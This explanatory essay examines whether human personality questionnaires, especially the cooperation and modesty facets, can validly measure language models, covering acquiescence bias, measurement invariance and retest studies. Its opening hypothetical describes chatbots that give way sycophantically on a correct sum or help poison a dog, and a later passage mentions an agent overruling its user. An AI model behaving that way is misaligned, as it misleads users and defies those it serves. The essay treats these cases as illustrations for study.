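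A hypothetical chatbot, A, never insults anyone. When a user asks it for 17 × 24, it correctly answers 408. The user insists, with growing irritation, that the answer is 398, and A apologises and agrees. Later the user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and A politely declines.

A's instruction-following is mixed, since it did the sum but then refused a request. It refuses harmful requests, at least in this case, and it was sycophantic about the arithmetic. It deferred in one conflict, held firm in another and showed no anger in either, which suggests fairly high but not extreme compliance as the definitions describe it. On the four-item cooperation scale, however, A can truthfully answer 1 to every statement, which gives it 20 out of 20 after reverse-scoring.

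| Chatbot | Correct answer under pressure | Dangerous request | Insults users | Cooperation score if it answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives way | Refuses | No | 20 |
| B | Politely keeps to 408 | Refuses | No | 20 |
| C | Gives way | Helps | No | 20 |
| D | Keeps to 408 | Refuses | Yes | Below 20 |

The scale gives B and C the same score, although most people would want B and should be wary of C. It distinguishes only D, which has worse manners than B but equally good arithmetic and judgement. A user therefore can't tell from a perfect cooperation score whether a model will stick to a correct answer.

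### Better than whom?

The item "Believe that I am better than others" makes no sense without a comparison group. *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, presents a form with two statements per facet. Respondents are told to describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has no sex, no acquaintances and no age in the relevant sense.

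A model could compare itself with people in general. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* against testing AI with human instruments, note that OpenAI's technical report compared GPT-4's results on exams such as the SAT and LSAT with those of human candidates. A model that has outscored most candidates can truthfully claim to be better than others at the exam. But the statement on the modesty scale is about personal worth, which exam results don't establish for people or for models.

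The comparison group could instead be other models. Sühr and colleagues found about 4,500 on one public leaderboard, many of them built from a very small number of pretrained models. A model that compared itself with them would largely be comparing itself with altered copies of itself and its near relatives. Since the questionnaire does not specify a group that a model could belong to, two models that rate their own abilities the same might answer differently because they interpreted "others" differently.

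"Think highly of myself" and "Have a high opinion of myself" mean almost the same thing. Any respondent who understands English should answer them alike, so agreement between them is poor evidence that a model has a settled view of itself. A model's conduct could still make both statements true, for instance if it consistently rated its own essays above equally good essays by others, or skipped checks on its own code that it would run on someone else's.

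"Boast about my virtues" is the only modesty item that researchers could check directly against a model's transcripts, provided they exclude cases in which the user asked for a sales pitch. Maples and colleagues omit it from their 60-item version, which keeps "Believe that I am better than others" and "Think highly of myself". A study that uses this version therefore scores a model's modesty entirely from its answers about its opinion of itself.

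### Accurate confidence, hedging and disclaimers

Suppose that two chatbots each solve 90 problems out of 100, after one predicted that it would solve 90 and the other predicted 60. The first was accurate, while the second was modest in the sense of playing down its achievements, but wrong. A developer who trains a model to estimate its abilities correctly is not training it to be modest in this sense, and may make it less so. The broader definition, humility without low self-esteem, is compatible with accuracy, but a model cannot express it through the four statements. A model that correctly says it solves 90 per cent of such problems may seem to have a high opinion of itself.

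Hedging expresses doubt about a particular claim, as in "The capital may be Canberra," whereas modesty is about how one rates oneself. A chatbot could hedge while boasting, for example by writing that the capital may be Canberra and that nobody knows geography better than it does.

A gentle manner also differs from a modest opinion of oneself. Costa and McCrae's sample client has a low modesty score, yet the same printout predicts that people would describe him as "modest, submissive". That prediction is based on his low standing on two broad interpersonal dimensions, love and status, rather than on his opinion of himself. People often call a quiet, unassertive manner modest, and a polite chatbot may be modest only in that sense.

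Some assistants have learned to say that, as an AI, they hold no opinion of themselves. Such an assistant would deny thinking highly of itself, but it would also deny thinking poorly of itself. If it gives a 1 to all four statements, it scores 20 out of 20 for modesty. If it declines to answer, its score depends on how the researcher counts refusals. Sühr and colleagues counted GPT-4's refusals as "Neutral; no opinion" in an experiment with another questionnaire. Under that rule the same disclaimer would score 12 out of 20, the exact midpoint, and neither score would reflect a humble opinion of oneself.

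### Modesty as part of honesty

The HEXACO inventory treats modesty more as a matter of entitlement than of self-regard. According to Lee and Ashton, high scorers see themselves as ordinary people with no claim to special treatment, while low scorers feel superior and entitled to privileges that others lack. Modesty belongs to the honesty-humility domain, along with Sincerity, Fairness and Greed Avoidance. The inventory measures satisfaction with oneself separately, under Social Self-Esteem, a facet of extraversion.

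Two of the four IPIP modesty statements would fit better there. A chatbot that calls itself an excellent translator and asks for nothing in return looks immodest on the IPIP scale but, as far as privileges are concerned, modest by the HEXACO description. Entitlement may also be easier to look for in a model. It might show in an agent that insists on overruling its user, or argues that limits on other software should not apply to it. The HEXACO wording still needs adapting, because a model that saw itself as an ordinary person would be mistaken.

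People's answers support treating modesty as a trait of its own, although the two inventories disagree about where it belongs. In *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* (2018), 1,205 people answered 131 statements from 22 agreeableness scales. Factor analysis of 104 of the statements produced five facets: compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty. None of the five was named compliance. The boundaries of the compliance facet therefore depend more on the decisions of the NEO's developers than those of modesty do, and researchers who look for compliance in models are using a grouping that is open to dispute even in people.

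### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read language models' personality scores as measurements of the human trait. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died, because it has no pulse.

Their argument starts from how psychologists make a test, which is by choosing statements and estimating how each relates to the trait in a defined population. The meaning of a score depends on those estimates. This is true of the NEO facets. Costa and colleagues chose the final items using data from 1,539 adults and compared the new scales with other questionnaires in a second sample of 394.

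The next premise is that language models do not belong to that population. In the simplest case, the answer to statement i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, λᵢ is the loading, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is random error. Psychologists estimated the loadings from people, and nothing guarantees the same values in models. That is a reason to check, not proof of failure. Modesty nearly fell apart as a scale in Greek, but most of the other facets survived the translation.

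Sühr and colleagues then question whether human traits apply to models. Human traits summarise regularities in the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, and models may have different regularities. They suggest that anxiety and trust might be meaningless for a model, but do not discuss compliance or modesty. Some of the statements above support their argument better than others. Yelling and revenge depend on a voice and a memory, but a chatbot can literally insult people or boast.

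The final premise is that scores from two groups are comparable only under measurement invariance, which they define as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Comparing a model's scores with people's requires measurement invariance, meaning that at any given level of the trait, the distribution of answers must be the same whether or not we know which group the respondent belongs to. Similar averages don't establish this. In one human sample, the average domain scores lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, and a model could score in that range because of habits unrelated to personality. The requirement is sound, but it concerns comparisons with people. Ranking models only against each other requires invariance among the models, which Sühr and colleagues say we cannot take for granted either.

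They also gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times at temperature 1.0, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. They had to drop eighteen items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. One of the remaining items, about being inventive, had a loading of .60 on openness among 470 people and .25 in GPT-4. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variation in answers to that item that openness explains, which is 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4.

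The experiment is weaker than the argument it illustrates. The human loading reflects differences between 470 people, while the model's loading reflects differences between a hundred runs of GPT-4. A perfectly stable level of openness in GPT-4 would itself produce a low loading, close to zero, because the runs would differ only by chance. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that they also failed to find invariance when they created variation with persona prompts or random first answers. The example also covers only one openness item in one old model, and doesn't test agreeableness or its facets.

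The argument shows that nobody should read a model's facet score as a measure of the human trait until someone has revalidated the scale for models. The paper's subtitle, "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", goes further than the argument supports, because researchers cannot revalidate a scale for models without giving it to models.

### Items as indirect indicators

A defender of the questionnaires can accept all this and reply that a statement can be useful even if it is not literally true or false of the respondent. Psychologists have long built scales on that principle. In one method Johnson describes, people who know one another well nominate the most extraverted and most introverted among them. The psychologist keeps the statements that the two sets of nominees answer differently, whatever the statements are about, and tests them on a second sample.

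Researchers could do the same with models. Raters would read transcripts of many models in disputes and pick out the most and least combative. Perhaps the most combative models would answer "Yell at people" with a 2 and the least combative with a 1. If the difference held up in new models, the statement would be a useful warning sign even though none of the models has a voice. This method doesn't require models to answer as people do, and the argument of Sühr and colleagues doesn't rule it out.

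But this defence gives up the claim that the human evidence carries over. Researchers would have to repeat Goldberg's selection of statements with models, which can only work if models differ in their answers. If every assistant denies insulting anyone, that statement can't predict differences between them. The statements must also predict what models do, not just how they answer another questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues warn that a new benchmark may agree with older ones because all of them measure the same wrong thing, and two self-report questionnaires could agree for a similar reason.

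We should also expect scales built by this method to predict outcomes only modestly. Johnson cites a 1972 comparison by Goldberg in which such scales correlated about .30 with the most predictable outcomes in people and about .20 with the least predictable, or 9 and 4 per cent of the variance. For models, Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality did not rank models in the same order as their performance on related tasks. A cooperation scale might do better, which would justify calling its score a predictor of combative replies, but calling it a measure of compliance would require further evidence.

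## How a habit of agreeing or disagreeing can produce a facet score

On Johnson's 120-item form, agreeing with any cooperation or modesty statement lowers the score, so a respondent who rejects statements regardless of content will look peaceable and humble. Psychologists call the habit of agreeing regardless of content acquiescence, or yea-saying, and the opposite habit nay-saying. Meyer and colleagues tested whether such habits explain why language models' scores differ, and concluded that these habits explain most of the differences in the five domains.

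### Separating the trait from the habit

The test needs statements worded in both directions. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while a yea-sayer agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 when answers run from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale, is θ. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed statement, where agreement raises the score, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, where agreement lowers it. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who tends to agree whatever the statement says and negative for one who tends to disagree, and ε is random error.

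Take a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of −0.5. Leaving out the error, the answer to a forward-keyed statement is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the answer to a reverse-keyed one is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The trait pushes the two answers apart and the bias pushes both down. Over many statements, the average forward answer F and the average reversed answer R (before any recoding) come to

F = θ + b  and  R = 2m − θ + b

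and a researcher can solve for both unknowns:

θ = m + (F − R)/2  and  b = (F + R)/2 − m

With F = 3.5 and R = 1.5, this returns the 4 and the −0.5.

The same reasoning works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With enough statements to average out the error, the correlation ρ then gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

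bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that bias plays no part, and +1 means that the trait plays none.

### Models and people on the same 300 statements

Meyer and colleagues compared their 56 models with 20,993 people from Johnson's archive who had answered the same 300-item IPIP-NEO. They ran the models at temperature zero and told them to reply with one of the valid answers and nothing else. The table shows the correlation between F and R in each domain. The middle column leaves out the five models that gave the same answer to every statement.

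| Domain | 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The signs are opposite in every row. Bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. The two groups are closest on agreeableness, at about 81 per cent for models and 16 per cent for people. Without the five constant responders, the formula still gives about 78 per cent for agreeableness in models.

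These results are for whole domains. Meyer and colleagues do not report separate correlations for cooperation or modesty, so the share of bias in those two scales is unknown.

The confidence interval for agreeableness in models runs from +.42 to +.75, well above zero. It is probably somewhat too narrow, because the team counted different sizes of the same model, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, as separate respondents, and models with much the same training data are likely to respond in similar ways. Even so, the interval would have to be far wider to include the human value.

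Negation is another possible cause, since reverse-keyed statements often contain a "not" and language models handle negation unreliably. When Meyer and colleagues recalculated the correlations without the negated reverse-keyed statements, the correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08.

The word "bias" may not suit some of the models, though. The calculation counts anything that pushes answers to forward and reversed statements in the same direction as bias. A model might reject "Love large parties" because it has never been to one, and reject "Avoid crowds" for the same reason. Both answers are true, but together they count as nay-saying. Some of the negative bias may therefore be accurate denials of statements that don't apply, which would fit the team's remark that many items presuppose a body or a will. This can't explain the models that lean towards agreement. It also doesn't make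 the score valid, because such denials are not evidence of the trait.

Meyer and colleagues also doubt that the bias comes from sycophancy. A model trained to please should tend to agree, but the models' bias scores fall on both sides of zero. This calculation would not count socially desirable answering as bias, because a model answering that way would accept the kind statements and reject the unkind ones, as an agreeable respondent would. The "trait" part of the split therefore contains anything that makes a model answer according to content, including a tendency to describe itself flatteringly.

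### Bigger models, better models and other prompts

Among the 46 open models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the bias is barely smaller in larger models. The correlation between the absolute size of a model's bias and the logarithm of its parameter count ranges from −.14 to −.25 across the five domains, and none of the correlations is statistically significant.

In April 2026, the team queried the ten proprietary models (three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok). Their bias was significantly smaller than the open models' on agreeableness and neuroticism. It matched the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was roughly double the median person's on openness and extraversion.

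The match on agreeableness offers limited reassurance because random error makes the median person look more biased than they are. Each person's estimated bias contains some error, and when the sign is dropped, that error makes the bias look larger on average. Individual errors cancel out in the average human profile, and when Meyer and colleagues compared the models with that profile, the proprietary models were consistently more biased. Their forward and reversed averages also correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open models. With only ten models, the team describes this pattern without drawing inferences from it.

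The researchers then widened the test to 29 scales and tasks by adding a battery on risk-taking, and asked how each one's internal consistency depends on its keying. Their model implies a simple answer. After recoding, two statements keyed in the same direction have a covariance of

variance of θ + variance of b

and two statements keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of

variance of θ − variance of b

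When all the items on a scale are keyed in the same direction, a bias toward agreeing or disagreeing makes them correlate just as a trait would. On a balanced scale, the bias raises scores on some items and lowers them on others, so these effects roughly cancel and leave the trait.

The models behaved almost exactly like this. Across the 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people. Scales keyed entirely or almost entirely forward had alphas of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally call excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to around zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. An alpha of .90 from a group of models on a scale keyed in one direction is therefore no evidence for the trait the scale is named after.

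How the team asked the questions also made little difference. Across ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in both large and small models. Eight of the conditions varied whether earlier items were visible, whether the team used generated answers or the model's probabilities for each option, and whether the options appeared in normal or reversed order. The other two gave the models real people's earlier answers. These checks cover only open models, and they concern the whole set of measures, not agreeableness by itself.

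### What the habit does to cooperation and modesty

The 300-item form has enough statements of both kinds in each domain for the split to work, but the short forms lack enough of both in the compliance and modesty facets. The result below is derived from the model above and the published scoring keys. Meyer and colleagues do not report it.

Johnson's scoring key for the 120-item form reverses all four cooperation statements and all four modesty statements. For a reverse-keyed statement, k is −1 and the answer before recoding is

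x = 3 − (θ − 3) + b + ε = 6 − θ + b + ε

The scorer subtracts it from 6 and gets

6 − x = θ − b − ε

Each recoded answer is the trait (θ) minus the bias (b), with some error, and four of them add up to 4θ − 4b on average. Collecting more answers removes the error but not the bias. A cooperation score of 16 out of 20 could come from a fairly cooperative respondent with no bias (θ = 4, b = 0), a middling one who leans one point towards disagreement (θ = 3, b = −1), or an extremely cooperative one who leans one point towards agreement (θ = 5, b = 1). The cooperation score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it gives one equation with two unknowns.

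In the extreme case, a respondent answers 2 to every item. They express no view, because they give the same answer to a statement and to its opposite. The table gives the facet scores of this respondent and of one who answers 4 to every item, on Johnson's form and on the 60-item form by Maples and colleagues. The midpoint of a facet is 12 on Johnson's form and 6 on the 60-item form.

| Scale | 120 items: forward / reversed | All 2s | All 4s | 60 items: forward / reversed | All 2s | All 4s |
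|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3 / 1 | 10 | 14 | 2 / 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Morality | 0 / 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 / 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Altruism | 2 / 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 / 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Cooperation | 0 / 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 / 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Modesty | 0 / 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 / 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Sympathy | 2 / 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 / 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreeableness | 7 / 17 | 82 | 62 | 6 / 6 | 36 | 36 |

On the 120-item form, a respondent that answers 2 to every item scores as peaceable, humble, scrupulous and slightly distrustful. One that answers 4 to every item scores as quarrelsome, vain, unscrupulous and rather trusting. Both profiles are plausible, so a reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake them for evidence of personality.

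Few models are that extreme, but the effect is proportional to the bias. A bias of half a point towards disagreement adds 2 points to both cooperation and modesty, on scales that run from 4 to 20. Because the same b enters both scores, the two facets will also rise and fall together across models with different biases, which complicates any study of factor structure.

The 60-item form is worse in one respect, because its agreeableness domain is balanced but none of the facets within it are. The domain has six statements keyed in each direction, according to the table *A Comparison between the 5 Broad Domains*, so a respondent who answers 2 to every statement gets exactly the middle agreeableness score of 36. But three facets are keyed entirely forward and three entirely in reverse, so the errors cancel only when someone adds the facets up. Checking the domain for balance therefore doesn't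 rule out this bias in the facet scores.

### The longer questionnaires

The 300-item form offers more protection. Johnson reports that 24 of its 60 agreeableness statements (40 per cent) are forward-keyed, an average of four forward and six reversed statements per facet. With that keying, a constant answer of 2 gives 32 on a scale from 10 to 50, only 2 points above the midpoint. Individual facets can be more or less balanced than this average. A study that used the long form therefore deserves more trust on this point than one that used either short form, although a small bias remains.

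The agreeableness domain of the NEO PI-R is closer to even, with 26 forward-keyed statements and 22 reversed. A respondent who answered 2 throughout would score 140 on a scale from 48 to 240, which is 4 points below the midpoint. California POST describes the inventory as balanced to control for acquiescence and nay-saying.

These counts are for the domain, and the 60-item form shows how little they guarantee about a facet. For an eight-item facet with f forward-keyed statements, the bias changes the total by

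(2f − 8) × b

If four of the eight compliance statements are reverse-scored, the bias cancels out, and a respondent who answers 2 to every statement scores 24, the midpoint. If all eight were reverse-scored, the same respondent would score 32. An even split across the domain makes a roughly balanced facet more likely, but only the facet's own line in the scoring key shows the actual number. Anyone who reports a compliance or modesty score for a model should also report how many of that facet's statements are reverse-scored.

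Costa and McCrae's manual advises caution if a respondent chooses "agree" or "strongly agree" for more than 150 of the 240 statements, or for fewer than 50. Both constant responders would fail this check, with 0 and 240 agreements. The rule is easy to apply to a model, and a study that omits it skips a check that psychologists would make on a person. But it catches only severe cases. A model that gave 60 statements a 4 and the other 180 a 2 would pass, although its average answer of 2.5 is half a point below the midpoint. If that lean were unrelated to the statements' content, it would be enough to add the 2 points calculated above to a fully reversed four-item scale.

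### Johnson's case for unbalanced scales

Johnson defended putting internal consistency ahead of balanced keying. To reach an alpha of at least .70 with only four items, he sometimes had to use statements that were all keyed in the same direction. He also saw little convincing evidence that response bias matters much in personality tests. He cited Rorer, who argued against its importance in 1965, and Schriesheim and Hill, who reported in 1981 that adding reversed items to counter acquiescence can make answers less accurate.

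To test this, he picked 29 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "Trust others" and "Distrust people", and took each person's average answer to all 58 as an index of acquiescence. He subtracted this index from every answer and divided the result by the standard deviation of the person's answers to the same 58 statements. If bias had been distorting the scores, this correction should have brought them closer to acquaintances' ratings, but the average correlation for the five domains fell from .46 to .08 with one rating questionnaire and from .40 to .05 with the other. The factors also became less similar to those of the NEO PI-R, though agreeableness declined least, with its congruence falling from .87 to .81.

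For people this defence is reasonable, mainly because of the uncorrected figures. Scores that correlate .46 with acquaintances' reports cannot consist mostly of a habit of saying yes. The collapse after correction is harder to interpret. Removing a small bias should change little, so the procedure must have removed something else, and a likely cause is that it divides by the spread of each person's answers. Suppose one person answers each pair of opposites with 5 and 1, and another with 4 and 2. Both have an index of 3, but the first person's answers lie 2 points from it, with a spread of about 2, and the second person's lie 1 point from it, with a spread of about 1. Dividing by the spread gives both people answers of about +1 and −1, which removes the difference between a strong trait and a mild one. Johnson's test shows that this correction does harm, but subtracting the index without dividing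 might not.

There are better reasons not to apply his conclusion to models. The acquiescence index in his Oregon sample ran from 2.55 to 3.66, so even the most extreme person was less than 0.7 of a point from the midpoint. A model that always answered 4 would have an index of 4, higher than anyone's in that sample. The correction could not be calculated for the five constant responders in the study by Meyer and colleagues, because their answers have a standard deviation of zero. A crude correction can easily do more harm than good when bias accounts for a sixth or less of the differences between respondents, but leaving the bias in is the greater risk when it accounts for four fifths. Models also have no acquaintances whose ratings could show that the uncorrected scores were sound, so researchers would have to test the models' behaviour instead.

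A researcher can correct for this bias by estimating b from the balanced parts of the questionnaire and adding 4b to the cooperation score. For the respondent who always answers 2, b is −1, so the corrected score is 16 − 4 = 12, the midpoint, as it should be for someone who has expressed no view. But none of Johnson's 29 pairs comes from cooperation or modesty, because neither facet has a forward-keyed statement to pair. The estimate has to come from trust, altruism and other facets, which assumes that the model's bias is equally strong on every topic. This assumption has some support from Meyer and colleagues, who found that a model's bias is most stable within a single inventory and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

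They also propose reversing the order of the answer labels on half of the items, which needs no new statements. Nobody had tested this remedy when they wrote. It should correct for a model's preference for a particular number or position, but not for a preference for the word "inaccurate" wherever it appears in the list. Correcting for that preference requires statements that describe modest or peaceable behaviour.

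### If training has made the models alike

The most important objection to Meyer and colleagues concerns what their percentages are percentages of. They divide up the differences between models. Developers train assistants towards much the same polite and helpful manner, so the models may differ very little in agreeableness while all of them are in fact agreeable. Imagine a group whose trait levels centre on 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and whose biases centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. The bias share is

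0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80 per cent

This is almost the same as the figure for agreeableness in the real models, yet nearly every model in the imaginary group has a clearly agreeable trait level. A high bias share is therefore compatible with a real disposition in each model. That number alone is not enough to show that the profiles are "largely a measurement artifact", as the paper's title claims.

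The trait estimates for single models help to test the objection, because they don't depend on how much the models differ. If the objection fully explained the results, the estimates would cluster well away from the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues instead found that they cluster near the midpoint in every domain, including agreeableness. A respondent who ignored the content of the items would score there. A model with truly average traits would too, but it is odd for assistants trained to be kind and calm to score in the middle on both agreeableness and neuroticism.

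The objection also implies that a model's forward-keyed and reversed statements should produce much the same profile, at least if its bias is small relative to its trait. The team computed both profiles for each model on 14 scales, the five IPIP-NEO domains and nine measures of risk-taking. The average size of the bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across models, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. The mean was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The objection therefore fails for many of the open models, because the bias affects their individual scores as well as the comparison.

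It partly succeeds for the best models, whose bias is smaller. These averages also overstate the bias on personality measures, because across all models it was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on personality (0.30). On agreeableness, the proprietary models' bias was level with the median person's. A balanced agreeableness score from one of these models may well reflect mostly how it responds to the content of the statements. Balancing cannot show whether that response comes from a lasting disposition or a trained self-description.

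Even so, accepting the objection would undermine the rankings of models that researchers want. If the models really are nearly alike in agreeableness, the remaining differences in their scores come mostly from bias, so a ranking by agreeableness mostly reflects how they tend to use the answer scale. Such a ranking would be even worse on the short cooperation and modesty scales, where the bias counts in full.

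There is also evidence that models differ in some respects. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including pleasantness, concreteness and morality. Each model rated each word five times per scale, giving 74.9 million ratings in total. The researchers split each rating into what all the models share about the word, the model's general lean towards high or low numbers, the model's departure from both on that particular word, and noise. These word-specific departures made up 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine a word seems. Simulations without real departures never produced more than 0.033 per cent.

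Each model's departures were also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's departures on one scale from its departures on the other thirteen, and these predictions were on average between 1.74 and 3.43 times as good as predictions made from other models' departures. A trait would produce a similar pattern in a questionnaire, since a modest model would depart upwards on modest statements and downwards on boastful ones after its general lean had been removed. So the small trait differences that Meyer and colleagues found do not necessarily rule out stable differences. But an unusual rating of how feminine the word "lamp" is has no obvious bearing on whether a model gives way in an argument, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the departures predict any behaviour beyond the ratings.

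## What scores models get, and whether they hold when the test is repeated or reworded

Assistant models usually describe themselves as kind, careful and calm. AI Psychometrics Lab, a small independent project with no external funding, reports recent scores in *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026). Between December 2025 and March 2026, the lab collected 26 runs from 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Nemotron. For personality, it used Johnson's 120-item IPIP-NEO, presenting each item in a fresh session and collecting five answers per item.

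The lab's main averages cover 20 runs of default assistants. On a scale from 24 to 120, agreeableness averaged 104.3 and neuroticism 44.4, or 4.35 and 1.85 per item. A bias towards one answer can't alone explain this agreeableness score, because giving every statement the same answer yields at most 92, by answering 1 each time. Six of the 20 runs came from Nemotron, so the averages lean towards that model. Mistral-small-creative, which the lab ran only once, had the lowest agreeableness and the highest neuroticism.

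Other questionnaires give similar results. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five inventories to two GPT-4 models and three small Llama models, after rewording the items in case the models had memorised them. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average scores over 20 repeats of the Big Five Inventory (BFI), along with figures for humans.

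| Respondents | Questionnaire | Agreeableness (1–5) | Neuroticism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models, 20 runs | IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 4.35 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, three Llama models | IPIP-NEO, 60 items, reworded | 4.2 to 4.5 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | BFI | 4.24 to 4.27 | 1.96 to 2.11 |
| People | BFI | 3.66 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 0.85 human standard deviations above the human average on agreeableness and about 1.06 below it on neuroticism. Post-training probably explains part of this. *Personality Without Persons?* compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. Across the study's 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores, so the profile is mostly shared across assistants.

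### The missing facet scores

All of these results are for domains. AI Psychometrics Lab had to add up six facet totals to get each agreeableness score, but it published no scores for cooperation or modesty. The "Compliance" in its report, which the lab links to conscientiousness, comes from DISC, a separate questionnaire about behavioural style.

We can infer very little about either facet from the domain average. Each of the six facets is scored from 4 to 20, so the other five can contribute at most 100 points. An agreeableness average of 104.3 therefore shows only that modesty and cooperation each average at least 4.3, just above the minimum. Scores that extreme are unlikely, but a model could easily combine very high altruism with middling modesty.

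There are hints of such a split in the nearest published figures. *ValueBench* (2024) scored six older models on HEXACO facets from 0 to 10. Altruism ranged from 8.5 to 10. Forgiveness, which overlaps with compliance, ranged from 5.25 to 7.0, and modesty from 4.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 7.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. These scores describe what a model recommends to people, not how it describes itself. GPT-4 Turbo first turned each statement into a yes-or-no question from a confused person seeking advice. The tested model answered in up to 50 words, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how far the answer leaned towards yes. All six models scored higher on social self-esteem (7.25 to 9.5) than on modesty, but a model could advise people to think well of themselves and still be humble about its own work.

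HEXACO's agreeableness domain is closer to compliance than the NEO's, because it centres on forgiveness, flexibility and patience. Bhandari and colleagues' five models scored only 2.9 to 3.6 on it. Every HEXACO score the team reported lay between 2.9 and 4.0, so the agreeableness scores look more like a flat response to the questionnaire than a sign that assistants are kind without being especially yielding. In *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024), by contrast, three of the seven models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral) scored more than one standard deviation above people on HEXACO agreeableness.

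### The same questions again

Models can produce very similar profiles when the test is repeated unchanged. AI Psychometrics Lab measured the spread between runs of the same model, averaged over the five domains. The spread was 0.57 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.27 for Gemini 3 Flash, or about 0.02 and 0.18 per item. Only six of the 12 models had more than one run, usually two or three. Each run also averaged five answers per item, which removes much of the randomness a single administration would show.

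Bodroža and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave several questionnaires to each model twice, five days apart, and compared the answers item by item with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means all answers matched, and 0 means they matched no more often than expected by chance. The team used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses. Honesty-humility is the HEXACO domain that contains modesty.

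| Model | Agreeableness (BFI-2) | Agreeableness (HEXACO) | Honesty-humility (HEXACO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | .93 | .38 | .00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | .92 | .57 |
| GPT-4 | .49 | .22 | .09 |
| GPT-4o | .93 | .58 | .51 |
| Gemini | .76 | .05 | .11 |
| Llama 3 | .92 | .82 | .75 |
| Mixtral | .92 | .50 | .19 |

Scores for broad agreeableness were repeatable in most of the models. Scores for the two domains closest to compliance and modesty were less repeatable, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to measure these facets.

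However, kappa can be low even when a model hardly changes its answers. If a model gives a 5 on 15 of 16 items and a 4 on the other, and the second time gives the 4 on a different item, 14 of the 16 answers match. But because almost every answer is a 5, chance alone would produce about 88 per cent agreement, so kappa is −.07. Some of the low values may therefore reflect uniform answers. The prompt also told the models to pretend to be human, so some of the variation may come from models inventing a new person each time.

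### New wording and new order

Rerunning an identical prompt can't reveal whether a score depends on incidental details of the prompt. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli raised this problem early on. According to *LMLPA* (Zheng et al., 2025), they found that the same models got statistically different personality scores when the answer options changed order. A statistically significant difference can still be small, so the size of the shifts matters more. Shu and colleagues also called models unreliable in the title of a 2024 paper, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models were less stable than people on retesting, and that three ways of asking the same items produced different results.

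The PERSIST study, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026), measured the shifts on a larger scale. It tested 23 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and added DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models for experiments on reasoning. The team used the 44-item BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders, and the team also wrote 100 paraphrases of every item. The main experiments used a temperature of zero.

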